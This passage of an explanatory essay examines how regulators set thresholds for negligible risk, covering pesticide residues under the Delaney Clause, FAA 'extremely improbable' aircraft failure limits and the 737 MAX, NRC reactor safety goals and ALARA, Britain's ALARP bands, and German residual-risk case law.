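EPA tried a similar exception for pesticides in processed food. Farmers could legally leave some carcinogenic residue on raw crops, and the residue could remain in processed food if its concentration didn't exceed the raw-crop limit. If processing raised the concentration above that limit, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied.

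In 1988 EPA decided to keep allowing pesticide residues in food where the cancer risk was negligible. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, that generally meant a lifetime risk of one in a million or less. Opponents of the policy went to court over four pesticides whose residues EPA allowed in foods such as raisins, tomato products and flour.

EPA had a reasonable argument that strict enforcement could backfire. A National Academy of Sciences study had suggested that a ban might remove some pesticides while leaving more dangerous ones on the market, because the more dangerous ones did not become concentrated during processing. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit acknowledged the criticism but held that only Congress could change the scheme. Congress had passed the food version of the Clause partly because FDA had allowed small amounts of a carcinogenic pesticide, Aramite,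 in food, so it was hard to argue that Congress had never meant the Clause to cover pesticides.

The ruling added to the pressure for a new law. *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, described a debate in Congress and the Clinton administration over replacing the zero-risk standard with one of "negligible risk". In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required a reasonable certainty that the residues would cause no harm. Turner reads this standard as a risk limit of one in a million.

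*Dangerous Compromises of the FQPA*, a law review article about the Food Quality Protection Act, argues that the new law's requirements might increase the overall harm to public health.

The Delaney Clause still covers food and colour additives. The FDA relied on it in January 2025 to withdraw approval for Red No. 3 in food, although the agency said the dye causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that does not occur in humans.

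### De minimis exemptions after *Loper Bright*

An agency that wanted to exempt small cases could once also argue that the statute was unclear about them and that its own reading left them out. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

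An agency's power to exempt trivial matters does not depend on *Chevron*. *Alabama Power* was decided five years earlier, and the D.C. Circuit treated the two as separate grounds for an exemption in *Waterkeeper Alliance v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017). That case was about EPA's 2008 decision to exempt most farms from reporting ammonia and hydrogen sulphide released by animal waste. Federal law required anyone who released more than 100 pounds of either gas in a day to report it, but EPA said the farms' reports were unnecessary because it was unlikely to respond to them.

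The judges first rejected EPA's claim that the statutes were ambiguous. They then found that the reports were too useful to qualify for a de minimis exemption. When farmers stir manure pits before pumping them out, the gases can reach toxic levels, and people have died. Local officials said the reports could also help emergency crews find the source when a caller complained of a chemical smell at night.

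EPA had estimated that the exemption would save farms more than $60 million and a million hours of work over ten years. Under *Alabama Power*, those savings could not justify the exemption, because the reports had some real benefit. Congress exempted farms from the federal reporting requirement the following year.

*Waterkeeper* suggests that the exemption power will survive *Loper Bright*, and the D.C. Circuit still relies on *Alabama Power*. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, the court described *Alabama Power* as the basic framework "for nearly fifty years" for deciding when a change to a polluting plant requires a review. The judges noted that the framework lets EPA exempt changes that would increase emissions only trivially. The court was restating existing law, so this is weaker evidence than a ruling on a challenge to the power itself would be.

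Agencies can still win in court without deference. The D.C. Circuit (2025) reconsidered a case about how to measure a solar plant's capacity, in which it had first upheld the energy regulator's reading of the law under *Chevron*. Without deference, it again read the law to refer to the power the plant could supply to the grid, rather than everything its panels could generate. *Does Loper Bright Apply to the Clean Air Act* describes a continuing academic debate about when courts should still give an agency's views respectful consideration.

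*Loper Bright* may also affect which arguments a court can consider. Under the *Chenery* doctrine, judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. This could have mattered in *Waterkeeper*, where a poultry industry group explicitly invoked the de minimis power and EPA did not. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, highlights Judge Karen Henderson's suggestion that *Chenery* may no longer apply to purely legal questions in its commentary *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026). If so, a court might recognise a power to exempt trivial cases even if the agency had never claimed it. The agency would probably still have to show that the cases it exempted were trivial, because that depends on facts as well as law.

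## How do aircraft rules define an extremely improbable failure?

Aviation design rules explicitly allow regulators to accept remote risks, whereas the FDA had to find legal authority before it could ignore a one-in-nine-million cancer risk from a dye. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new airliner, the manufacturer must show that any system failure capable of destroying the aircraft is "extremely improbable".

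Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules contains this requirement but gives no number. The rules define an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. The familiar number, about one in a billion per flight hour, comes from an FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The European version, CS 25.1309, has almost the same wording. It appears in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency.

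### Grading failures by severity

Engineers begin by listing failure conditions. A failure condition is a state the aircraft could end up in, such as a total loss of hydraulic power, and it may have several possible causes. They grade each condition by its effects, and the grade determines how often it may happen:

| Grade | Effects | Term for the permitted probability | Approximate limit per flight hour |
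| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

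Each step up in severity cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. If each grade were 100 times as harmful as the last, probability times severity would stay constant. But the scale stops at catastrophic, and the FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities", so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill 400.

Grading a failure's severity is a matter of judgement. A manufacturer that grades a failure hazardous rather than catastrophic may let it happen 100 times as often. In drafting the latest version of the rule, the FAA proposed to read a "small number" of fatal injuries as exactly one. Manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive, and the FAA dropped the idea in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), saying it would keep accepting different readings for aircraft of different sizes.

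### Where one in a billion came from

British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, starting in the 1960s. FAA gives their reasoning in an appendix to the circular:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems, so accidents of that kind should happen less than once per 10 million hours.
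3. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check this total was impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion per hour.

The figure of 100 conditions was an assumption. If a modern airliner had 500 such conditions, each at the limit, system failures would cause an accident every 2 million hours, which is half the total accident rate the British started from. The FAA adopted the figures in 1982 and has kept them because it considers the safety record of aircraft designed this way acceptable. That is a reasonable defence of the whole method, but it doesn't show that a limit of one in a billion is better than, say, one in 300 million. The International Federation of Airworthiness says EASA plans to apply the same limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft that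 carry passengers over congested areas.

### What the limit allows

Airlines based in the EU made over 7.7 million flights in a year, according to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025). If flights averaged 2.5 hours, the length the FAA uses in a worked example, that would be about 19 million flight hours. If airlines worldwide flew about four times as much, or 80 million hours a year, a failure condition shared by every aircraft and occurring at exactly the permitted rate would cause an accident about once every 12 years. A hundred such conditions would cause about eight accidents a year.

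Real systems probably do much better than that. EASA counted 14 fatal accidents worldwide in 2024, with 304 deaths. If systems still account for about a tenth of accidents, they caused one or two of these. The FAA also says its figures are not targets for the accident rate.

For a very successful aircraft, the numerical limit is looser than the definition in words. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each flew 60,000 hours, or 300 million hours in total, a failure condition at the limit would have about a 26% chance of happening at least once. It is hard to say that nobody expects a failure with that chance. The FAA may also accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit, because the underlying data are imprecise, and that would raise the chance to about 59%.

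A passenger who spent 1,000 hours in the air over a lifetime would run a one-in-a-million risk of dying from a single catastrophic failure condition at the limit, assuming nobody survived it. A hundred such conditions would raise the risk to 1 in 10,000. These two figures happen to match the ends of EPA's range for cancer risk at hazardous waste sites.

### Two channels and a shared weakness

To estimate the probability of a failure condition, engineers often draw a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and work down to the component failures that could produce it. If any one of several failures could cause the condition, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when all of them are small. If several failures have to coincide, they multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

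Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, either of which can control it, and each fails once per 100,000 hours. On a one-hour flight, the chance that both fail is

10^−5 × 10^−5 = 10^−10,

or 1 in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the limit. Longer flights are riskier per hour because each computer has more time to fail before landing. On a ten-hour flight the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million, or one in a billion per hour, which is exactly at the limit.

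Now suppose that one in every 100 computer failures comes from something that disables both computers, such as overheating in the bay where they sit. That happens once per 10 million hours. On the one-hour flight, the total becomes

10^−10 + 10^−7 ≈ 10^−7,

which is 100 times the limit. Adding a third independent computer would cut the first term to 10^−15 and leave the second unchanged. To get the total below one in a billion, the manufacturer would have to ensure that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 computer failures had a shared cause.

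When a single cause makes several systems fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Examples in the FAA's circular include leaking fluid, a local fire, a lost power supply and a sensor that feeds several systems. If two computers run the same faulty software, or the same mechanic installs both incorrectly, they may fail together however reliable the hardware is. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to check separately the assumption that systems fail independently, for instance by examining which systems sit close together in the aircraft.

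### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

The design would break the rules even if overheating disabled both computers only once in 100 billion hours. Section 25.1309 prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers must assume that any one part, however reliable, will fail during any one flight, and design the aircraft to survive that failure.

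The rule can seem irrational because it would reject a single part that failed once in a trillion hours but could accept two parts that together failed once in a billion hours. If engineers knew those probabilities, the single part would be the better choice.

The FAA says that data on component failure rates are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates. The usual part-by-part analysis also tends to identify only the main ways a part can fail, so it could miss an intermittent short circuit that stops a monitor from detecting a fault. Engineers could not find an error in the estimate by testing, since one aircraft would take about 114,000 years of continuous flight to log a billion hours. With a second independent part, the aircraft can survive even if the engineers were badly wrong about the first.

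The ban has exceptions. Engineers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but they may not base that conclusion on a probability calculation. Other rules cover some dangerous single failures, such as an engine that breaks apart and throws debris through its casing. In 2024 the FAA also exempted jammed flight controls from the probability limits, which it considered impractical for jams, and covered them with a separate rule.

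If experience shows that a failure can happen, a manufacturer can't establish that it is extremely improbable just by calculating a probability below one in a billion.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a dangerous failure can get past both the one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on single failures. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down.

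The FAA approved the design in 2017 (Insurance Journal, 2019). A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, and investigators linked both to faulty data from a single sensor (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2019).

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had graded unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The rules allow a major failure to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours and to have a single cause. Boeing could therefore use one sensor without showing that the sensor's failure was extremely improbable.

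The grade depended on how pilots would respond, and Boeing assumed that they would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the controls and the trim. It had tested this in a simulator but, according to the board, had not simulated the faulty sensor. In the real failure, the same sensor set off several other warnings while the pilots were trying to work out what was wrong.

Boeing was relying on pilots to be extremely reliable. By a rough calculation, if a sensor fault triggered MCAS once per 100,000 hours, pilots could fail to recover in no more than 1 case in 10,000 for crashes to stay below one in a billion hours. It would be hard to show that any crew was that reliable in an emergency with several alarms sounding. The FAA's first response to the Lion Air crash also relied on pilots. Nine days after the crash, it ordered a flight manual change that gave crews a procedure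 for runaway trim, according to the summary in the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). The second crash came four months after that order.

The FAA then set up a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, which published its findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel criticised Boeing's design assumptions and found that nobody had evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents, Reuters reported. The FAA's specialists had known too little about MCAS to oversee it properly. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the panel found "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

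FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft for return to service. If Boeing had graded the failure catastrophic, the existing ban on single failures would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could lead to a crash.

### What FAA changed in 2024

The FAA's new system-safety rule took effect on 26 September 2024. It mainly addressed latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. For example, a backup valve might stay stuck for months because the crew never needs it. The FAA said its old rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft that a latent failure could leave one failure away from an accident.

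A worked example in FAA's circular shows why the one-in-a-billion limit did not solve this. A hidden failure arises four times per million hours and can persist for 1,000 hours, so FAA puts the chance that it is present at 4 in 1,000. A second failure, which happens once per 10 million hours, would then destroy the aircraft. The chance of the combination is

0.004 × 10^−7 = 4 × 10^−10

per hour, which is less than half the limit. But the average hides a large difference between flights. An aircraft that already has the hidden failure faces a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour, 250 times the average, and its passengers have no way of knowing.

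The new rule rejects this design. When two failures can combine to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must first show that further protection is impractical. The chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the chance of catastrophe must be "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 per hour. That is 10,000 times the usual limit, so the rule allows some flights to be far more dangerous than average as long as they are rare.

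The FAA originally proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for a much wider range of hidden failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would be burdensome for failures that could lead to an accident only if several others also happened. The FAA kept the limit as a legal requirement only for the two-failure cases. The change also brought its rule closer to EASA's, which had included similar limits since 2020.

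The rule applies to manufacturers seeking approval for new designs. It also requires them to make certain inspections mandatory and to design aircraft that warn crews of unsafe conditions in time to act. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) proposes further amendments, including updated safety assessment standards, but does not list a change to the one-in-a-billion limit.

The limits on hidden failures would not have fixed the main problem with the 737 MAX, because a single sensor fault could set off MCAS and Boeing misclassified how severe the result would be. The new guidance on pilots is more relevant. After the crashes, Congress told FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. In its circular, FAA now tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning, and to consider what happens if crews respond late or not at all. But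 FAA still does not think it feasible to estimate the probability of pilot error. Manufacturers may still assume in their analysis that pilots will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

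## How unlikely must a reactor accident be before regulators discount it?

For its first two decades, American reactor licensing had no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had to find that each plant gave the public "adequate protection", a phrase Congress never defined. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, engineers could not yet estimate how likely an accident was, so they chose a set of hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each and calculated how much radiation would reach the public.

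A nuclear plant's design basis was the set of accidents and natural events it had to withstand. Regulators included an accident if they judged it "credible". For example, they considered a burst cooling pipe credible, but not a burst pipe together with the failure of every emergency pump. Nobody said how improbable an accident had to be to count as incredible, so it was unknown how much risk the public still faced.

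In 1967 the British safety expert F. R. Farmer proposed limiting how often accidents could happen according to how much radioactive iodine they released. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that serious accidents, meaning those that caused a whole-body dose above 25 rem or a thyroid dose above 300 rem, should happen less than once per million reactor-years. (Americans receive about 0.3 rem of radiation a year from natural sources.) Three years later the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the same frequency limit, but for accidents as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. That standard was probably much looser, since a release could exceed the dose limits and still kill far fewer people than such a crash.

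The reactor company General Atomic based its cut-offs on the expected size of the industry. It would have required plants to withstand any accident that had at least a 50% chance of happening during the whole US nuclear programme, which it equated with 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This implies a programme of about 7,000 reactor-years, or 175 reactors running for 40 years. An accident with a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year would then have a 0.7% chance of happening, and the company did not expect such accidents to affect public health. Like aviation's definition of "extremely improbable", this cut-off depends on the size of the fleet, so one chosen for 175 reactors would be too loose for 1,000.

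### Following an accident step by step

In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which introduced probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk. Engineers draw an event tree, which starts with a mishap and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. They then estimate the probability of failure at each branch using fault trees, a method also used by aircraft engineers.

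Here is one path through an event tree for a plant that loses its electricity supply. The figures are illustrative:

| Event | Chance, given the events above | Frequency of the path so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grid supply fails | 1 in 20 per year | 1 in 20 per year |
| Both emergency diesel generators fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 per year |
| The steam-driven cooling pump fails | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400,000 per year |
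| Power does not return before the fuel overheats | 2 in 5 | 1 in 1 million per year |
| The containment building fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million per year |

Each probability depends on what has already gone wrong. If the grid failed because of a hurricane, repair crews may take longer to restore power, so the fourth figure should be higher.

The analyst also has to follow the path on which the steam-driven pump starts. The pump's controls need battery power, and the batteries run down after some hours. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that power is still off then, this path leads to fuel damage about once in 420,000 years, more than twice as often as the path on which the pump fails at once. Together, the two paths lead to fuel damage about once in 300,000 years.

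Reviewers in the 1960s might have dismissed both paths as incredible, because each requires several failures. In a risk assessment, the analyst adds their frequencies to those of every other path that ends in a damaged core, and the total is the core damage frequency.

### The 1986 safety goals

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and the presidential commission that investigated urged the NRC to explain how safe it thought reactors should be. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. Their general aim is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and the NRC set two numerical objectives for judging whether plants achieve it:

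- Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death that Americans already face. This applies to the average person within a mile of the plant.
- Running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer for people within 10 miles.

The NRC now takes its 0.1% safety goals to mean an individual risk of 1 in 2 million per year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 per year for cancer death. It considered a 0.1% increase in risk low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason for concern, though it did not say that a larger increase would be significant.

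Over 70 years the cancer objective allows a risk of about 1 in 7,000, slightly above the top of the range EPA uses for hazardous waste sites. But EPA's figure usually applies to someone with unusually high exposure, whereas the NRC averages the risk over everyone within 10 miles. Like other limits on individual risk, the objective doesn't depend on population size. A plant exactly at the limit, with a million people within 10 miles, would be expected to cause two cancer deaths a year.

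Calculating neighbours' deaths for every decision about a pump or valve is hard, so the NRC also uses targets for the reactor itself. In 1990 it endorsed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, had proposed the same figure in 1981 so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to operate.

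The target for releases of radiation took longer to settle. In 1986 the NRC proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". Its staff spent several years looking for a definition and concluded that, whichever one they chose, a one-in-a-million limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The NRC let them stop in 1993. In 1997 the staff proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a "large early release", meaning one that happens before people nearby can evacuate.

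The NRC uses these numbers to judge its regulations and proposed changes to plants, but they are not legal limits. For example, if a plant's core damage frequency is already above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that lower the figure or leave it unchanged. The goals exclude sabotage, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring its probability. They also count only harm to health, so a release that made a county uninhabitable without killing anybody would not breach them.

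### Aircraft crashes and other outside events

A plant's designers must also decide which outside events to prepare for, such as an explosion on a nearby railway or an airliner falling on the reactor. Under its review plan for licence applications, the NRC generally lets them leave out a type of accident if it is expected to cause a release above the siting dose limits no more than about once in 10 million years. The NRC may accept a calculated frequency of about once in a million years if there are good reasons to think the true frequency is lower.

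For aircraft on a nearby flight path, the NRC's formula is

P = C × N × A / w,

where P is the number of crashes into the plant per year, C is the crash rate per mile flown, N is the number of flights per year, A is the plant's effective area and w is the width of the flight path. The NRC has used a crash rate of 4 in 10 billion per mile for airliners. With 50,000 flights a year, an effective area of 0.02 square miles and a flight path 10 miles wide, P is 1 in 25 million per year, and the designers may ignore crashes. With 150,000 flights, P rises to about 1 in 8 million, which is over the limit. They could still exclude crashes by showing that only one in ten would cause a large enough release. The formula covers accidents only. It can't estimate how often someone will crash an airliner into a reactor on purpose.

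In 1990 the NRC's commissioners noticed that their staff sometimes interpreted "credible" more strictly than the one-in-a-million guideline for large releases, and told them to deal with the inconsistency. Some difference is justified, because the screening level applies to one type of accident at a time, while the guideline covers all types together. Ten types of outside event, each just under 1 in 10 million, would add up to almost one in a million.

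### Britain's three bands

British regulators divide risks into three bands instead of drawing one line. The Health and Safety Executive set out the scheme in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The figures are one person's chance of being killed per year:

| Band | Risk to a member of the public | What the operator must do |
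| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk there; regulators seldom ask for more |

For workers, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000.

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a rockfall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test therefore favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits does. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year, and a new filter would halve that risk for 30 years. The filter would prevent 0.15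 expected deaths, a benefit of £300,000 if a prevented death is worth £2 million. An ordinary comparison would reject a filter that cost £1 million, but under ALARP the operator might have to buy it. No fixed ratio defines gross disproportion, but if the threshold were ten to one, the operator would have to spend up to £3 million.

The legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies to risks below one in a million. Regulators don't expect to find many precautions worth demanding below that level, so they treat a "broadly acceptable" risk more as a low priority than as exempt.

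The British one in a million is a rate of deaths per person per year, so it isn't comparable to the NRC's abandoned guideline, which used the same number for large releases per reactor per year. The two American health objectives are comparable to the British bands. They add up to 2.5 in a million per person per year, which is just inside the "tolerable" band.

### Below regulatory concern

American radiation rules include a principle similar to ALARP, called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). Anyone licensed to use radioactive material must keep doses below fixed limits and make reasonable efforts to reduce them further. Under the linear no-threshold model, every dose carries some risk, so it isn't obvious when a licensee may stop reducing doses. Whipple records that radiation experts at the 1985 workshop on de minimis risk disagreed about whether ALARA should apply to trivial doses.

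The NRC tried to settle the question with *Below Regulatory Concern; Policy Statement* (1990). It proposed to consider exempting an activity from some or all regulation if the activity gave no individual more than 10 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year. For consumer products and other widely distributed materials, the limit would be 1 millirem. The NRC also limited population risk by requiring the total dose from any one activity to stay below 1,000 person-rem a year, which is what 100,000 people would receive at 10 millirem each.

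These doses are small compared with natural radiation, but the estimated risks were larger than many that other agencies regulated. A common estimate at the time was that each rem gives a person a 5 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer. At that rate, 10 millirem a year for 70 years carries a risk of about 1 in 2,900, or 350 in a million. The population limit allowed one expected death every two years from each exempted activity.

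According to Whipple, EPA's radiation staff had liked the phrase "below regulatory concern" because it avoided calling any risk acceptable. Critics of the NRC's policy saw it as deregulation anyway. Within a week, Senator George Mitchell told the Senate that the "radioactive waste deregulation policy" should not stand, as the law review article *Below Regulatory Concern* records. House members introduced bills to let states regulate waste that the NRC had exempted, and the agency's chairman discussed the bills in a letter to Congress (NRC (1990)). Greenpeace Action (1990) complained that hotel security staff had behaved threateningly at a public meeting in Atlanta.

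The NRC suspended the policy in 1991, and Congress revoked it in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, along with an earlier version from 1986. NRC (1993) announced the formal withdrawal. Whipple had suggested at the workshop that whether regulators could use a de minimis policy might depend more on public acceptance than on anything else, and that seems to have been right in this case.

### The 2025 order and the end of ALARA

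Without the exemption policy, ALARA still had no general lower limit. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider fixed dose limits instead. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations, saying that licensees had often continued reducing very low doses "without a reasonable stopping point".

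Only five years earlier, in 2021, the NRC had defended ALARA when it rejected three petitions to drop the linear model. The petitions argued, among other things, that low doses are good for people. The NRC said then that ALARA required reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It now says this description is still correct, but that the principle is too subjective in practice and inspectors could enforce it inconsistently. The industry seems to have chosen some of the excess spending itself, since the NRC also found that companies' benchmarks for spending on dose reduction were generally well above the agency's.

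Under the proposal, facilities would take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity," and said the dose limits were not changing (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). But the draft would let some workers exceed certain annual limits if their total dose over several years stayed within bounds, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the public limit.

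The proposal is harder to defend because the NRC would keep basing its limits on the linear model. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the agency confirmed the science behind the model while removing the principle based on it. The public limit is 100 millirem a year. By the 1990 estimate, a lifetime at that dose would carry a cancer risk of about 1 in 290, so people's actual risk depends largely on how far below the limit their doses stay. The NRC is counting on its other rules and on industry practice to keep doses low. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that facilities could keep their current programmes.

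The expected savings are modest. The NRC estimates them at $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, which would be about $100,000 per reactor even if they all went to the country's 90-odd power reactors.

The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The American Institute of Physics reported that the NRC planned to issue final rules in November, but the radiation rule apparently was not final by early December. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees.

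The order also sets a goal of raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. If every reactor just met the core damage target, going from 100 reactors to 400 would mean a core damage accident about every 25 years instead of every century. Better designs could more than offset this, because the estimated risks of new reactors are a tenth or less of those for existing ones. But many of the planned reactors are small, so reaching 400 gigawatts could take far more than 400 reactors.

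## What happens to catastrophes left outside the design basis?

An accident that regulators leave out of the design basis can still happen, and the plant's owner need not have built anything to stop it. Suppose 400 reactors have no protection designed for one type of accident because their designers expect it once in 20 million reactor-years. That is one accident every 50,000 years on average across the 400 reactors, but if the true frequency is 1,000 times higher, it is one every 50 years.

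German lawyers call the risk that remains once the required protection is in place *Restrisiko*, or residual risk, and the public has to bear it. German courts have argued since the 1970s about which dangers the state may put in this category.

### The Kalkar decision

In 1972 German authorities issued the first construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar, a fast breeder that would produce plutonium as it ran. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", and a lower court doubted that parliament could leave such a serious decision to officials with such vague wording to guide them.

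The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges said the Act permitted no residual damage but let officials license a reactor even when nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the accident, the lower it had to be. This resembles a probability limit that falls as the stakes rise, but the judges gave no number. They thought rigid rules would make reactors less safe, because officials had to keep adjusting the precautions as knowledge improved.

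The judges used "practical reason" to decide where precautions could stop. Roßnagel and Hentschel (2012) explain in *The legalities of a nuclear shutdown* that damage must seem practically impossible according to the best current science and technology. All citizens must bear the remaining uncertainty as a burden of living in a technological society. The court reasoned that demanding absolute certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and prohibit most technologies that need a state licence.

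That is a good argument for tolerating some risk, but it doesn't show that the burden is fairly shared. A farmer a mile from the reactor bears much more of the risk than somebody in Berlin. The argument also fits accidents nobody has thought of better than those engineers have identified and judged very improbable, because engineers could often do something about an accident they know is possible. Roßnagel and Hentschel read the decision as excusing only the accidents nobody has thought of. In their view, a risk becomes avoidable once someone has recognised it, and the state must then react.

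### Aircraft, terrorists and black holes

German licensing practice was more lenient. Officials used to treat protection against accidents outside the design basis as optional, because such accidents were so improbable. In 1997 the country's highest administrative court seemed to agree. It classed "hypothetical" accidents, which were too unlikely to design for, as a residual risk that neighbours could not sue over.

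The same court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008), took a different view in a case about a store for spent fuel at the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant. A man who lived about 6 kilometres away feared that terrorists would crash an airliner into the building or fire armour-piercing weapons at the fuel casks. The lower court had said that protection against terrorism served the general public, so no individual could claim it. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht sent the case back, saying that the number of people exposed to a risk does not change the risk to each of them, so a neighbour does not lose a claim just because thousands of others share the danger.

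The court also refused to treat everything outside the design basis as residual risk. The law already required precautions against dangers that scientists merely suspected, and the judges thought it absurd to require less against accidents that engineers had clearly identified. They rejected the idea of "minimising" residual risk, because a risk is not residual if a further precaution that is possible and that current science calls for would remove it.

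This gave neighbours only limited help, because officials still decide which risks are residual, and courts check only whether they used adequate data and current science. Even under this narrow review, the courts eventually ruled against the Brunsbüttel store because nobody had proved that its 120-centimetre walls would withstand aircraft and terrorist attacks, according to Strahlentelex (2015), a specialist newsletter.

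The Federal Administrative Court's *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021) allowed officials to ignore the risk of a deliberate air crash into a waste store at Isar 1, a closed reactor in Bavaria. The owner wanted to keep low- and medium-level waste there while dismantling the reactor. The judges found it inconceivable that terrorists would aim an airliner at the waste when there were reactor buildings next to it. But the Isar 1 reactor building had still held fuel when officials granted the licence, so the judges did not accept the lower court's view that an attack on that building was also a residual risk.

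Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) applied the Kalkar reasoning to fears of a much larger catastrophe. A German woman living in Zurich believed that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create black holes that would destroy the Earth. She wanted the German government to press for lower collision energies. The court said that the state must act on a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, and that harm on an "apocalyptic" scale must be practically excluded.

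A court refused to hear a German woman's complaint that an atom smasher would end the world. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found that she could not give a "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. Most physicists ruled the danger out, partly because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm. The few who disagreed claimed only that nobody had refuted their models.

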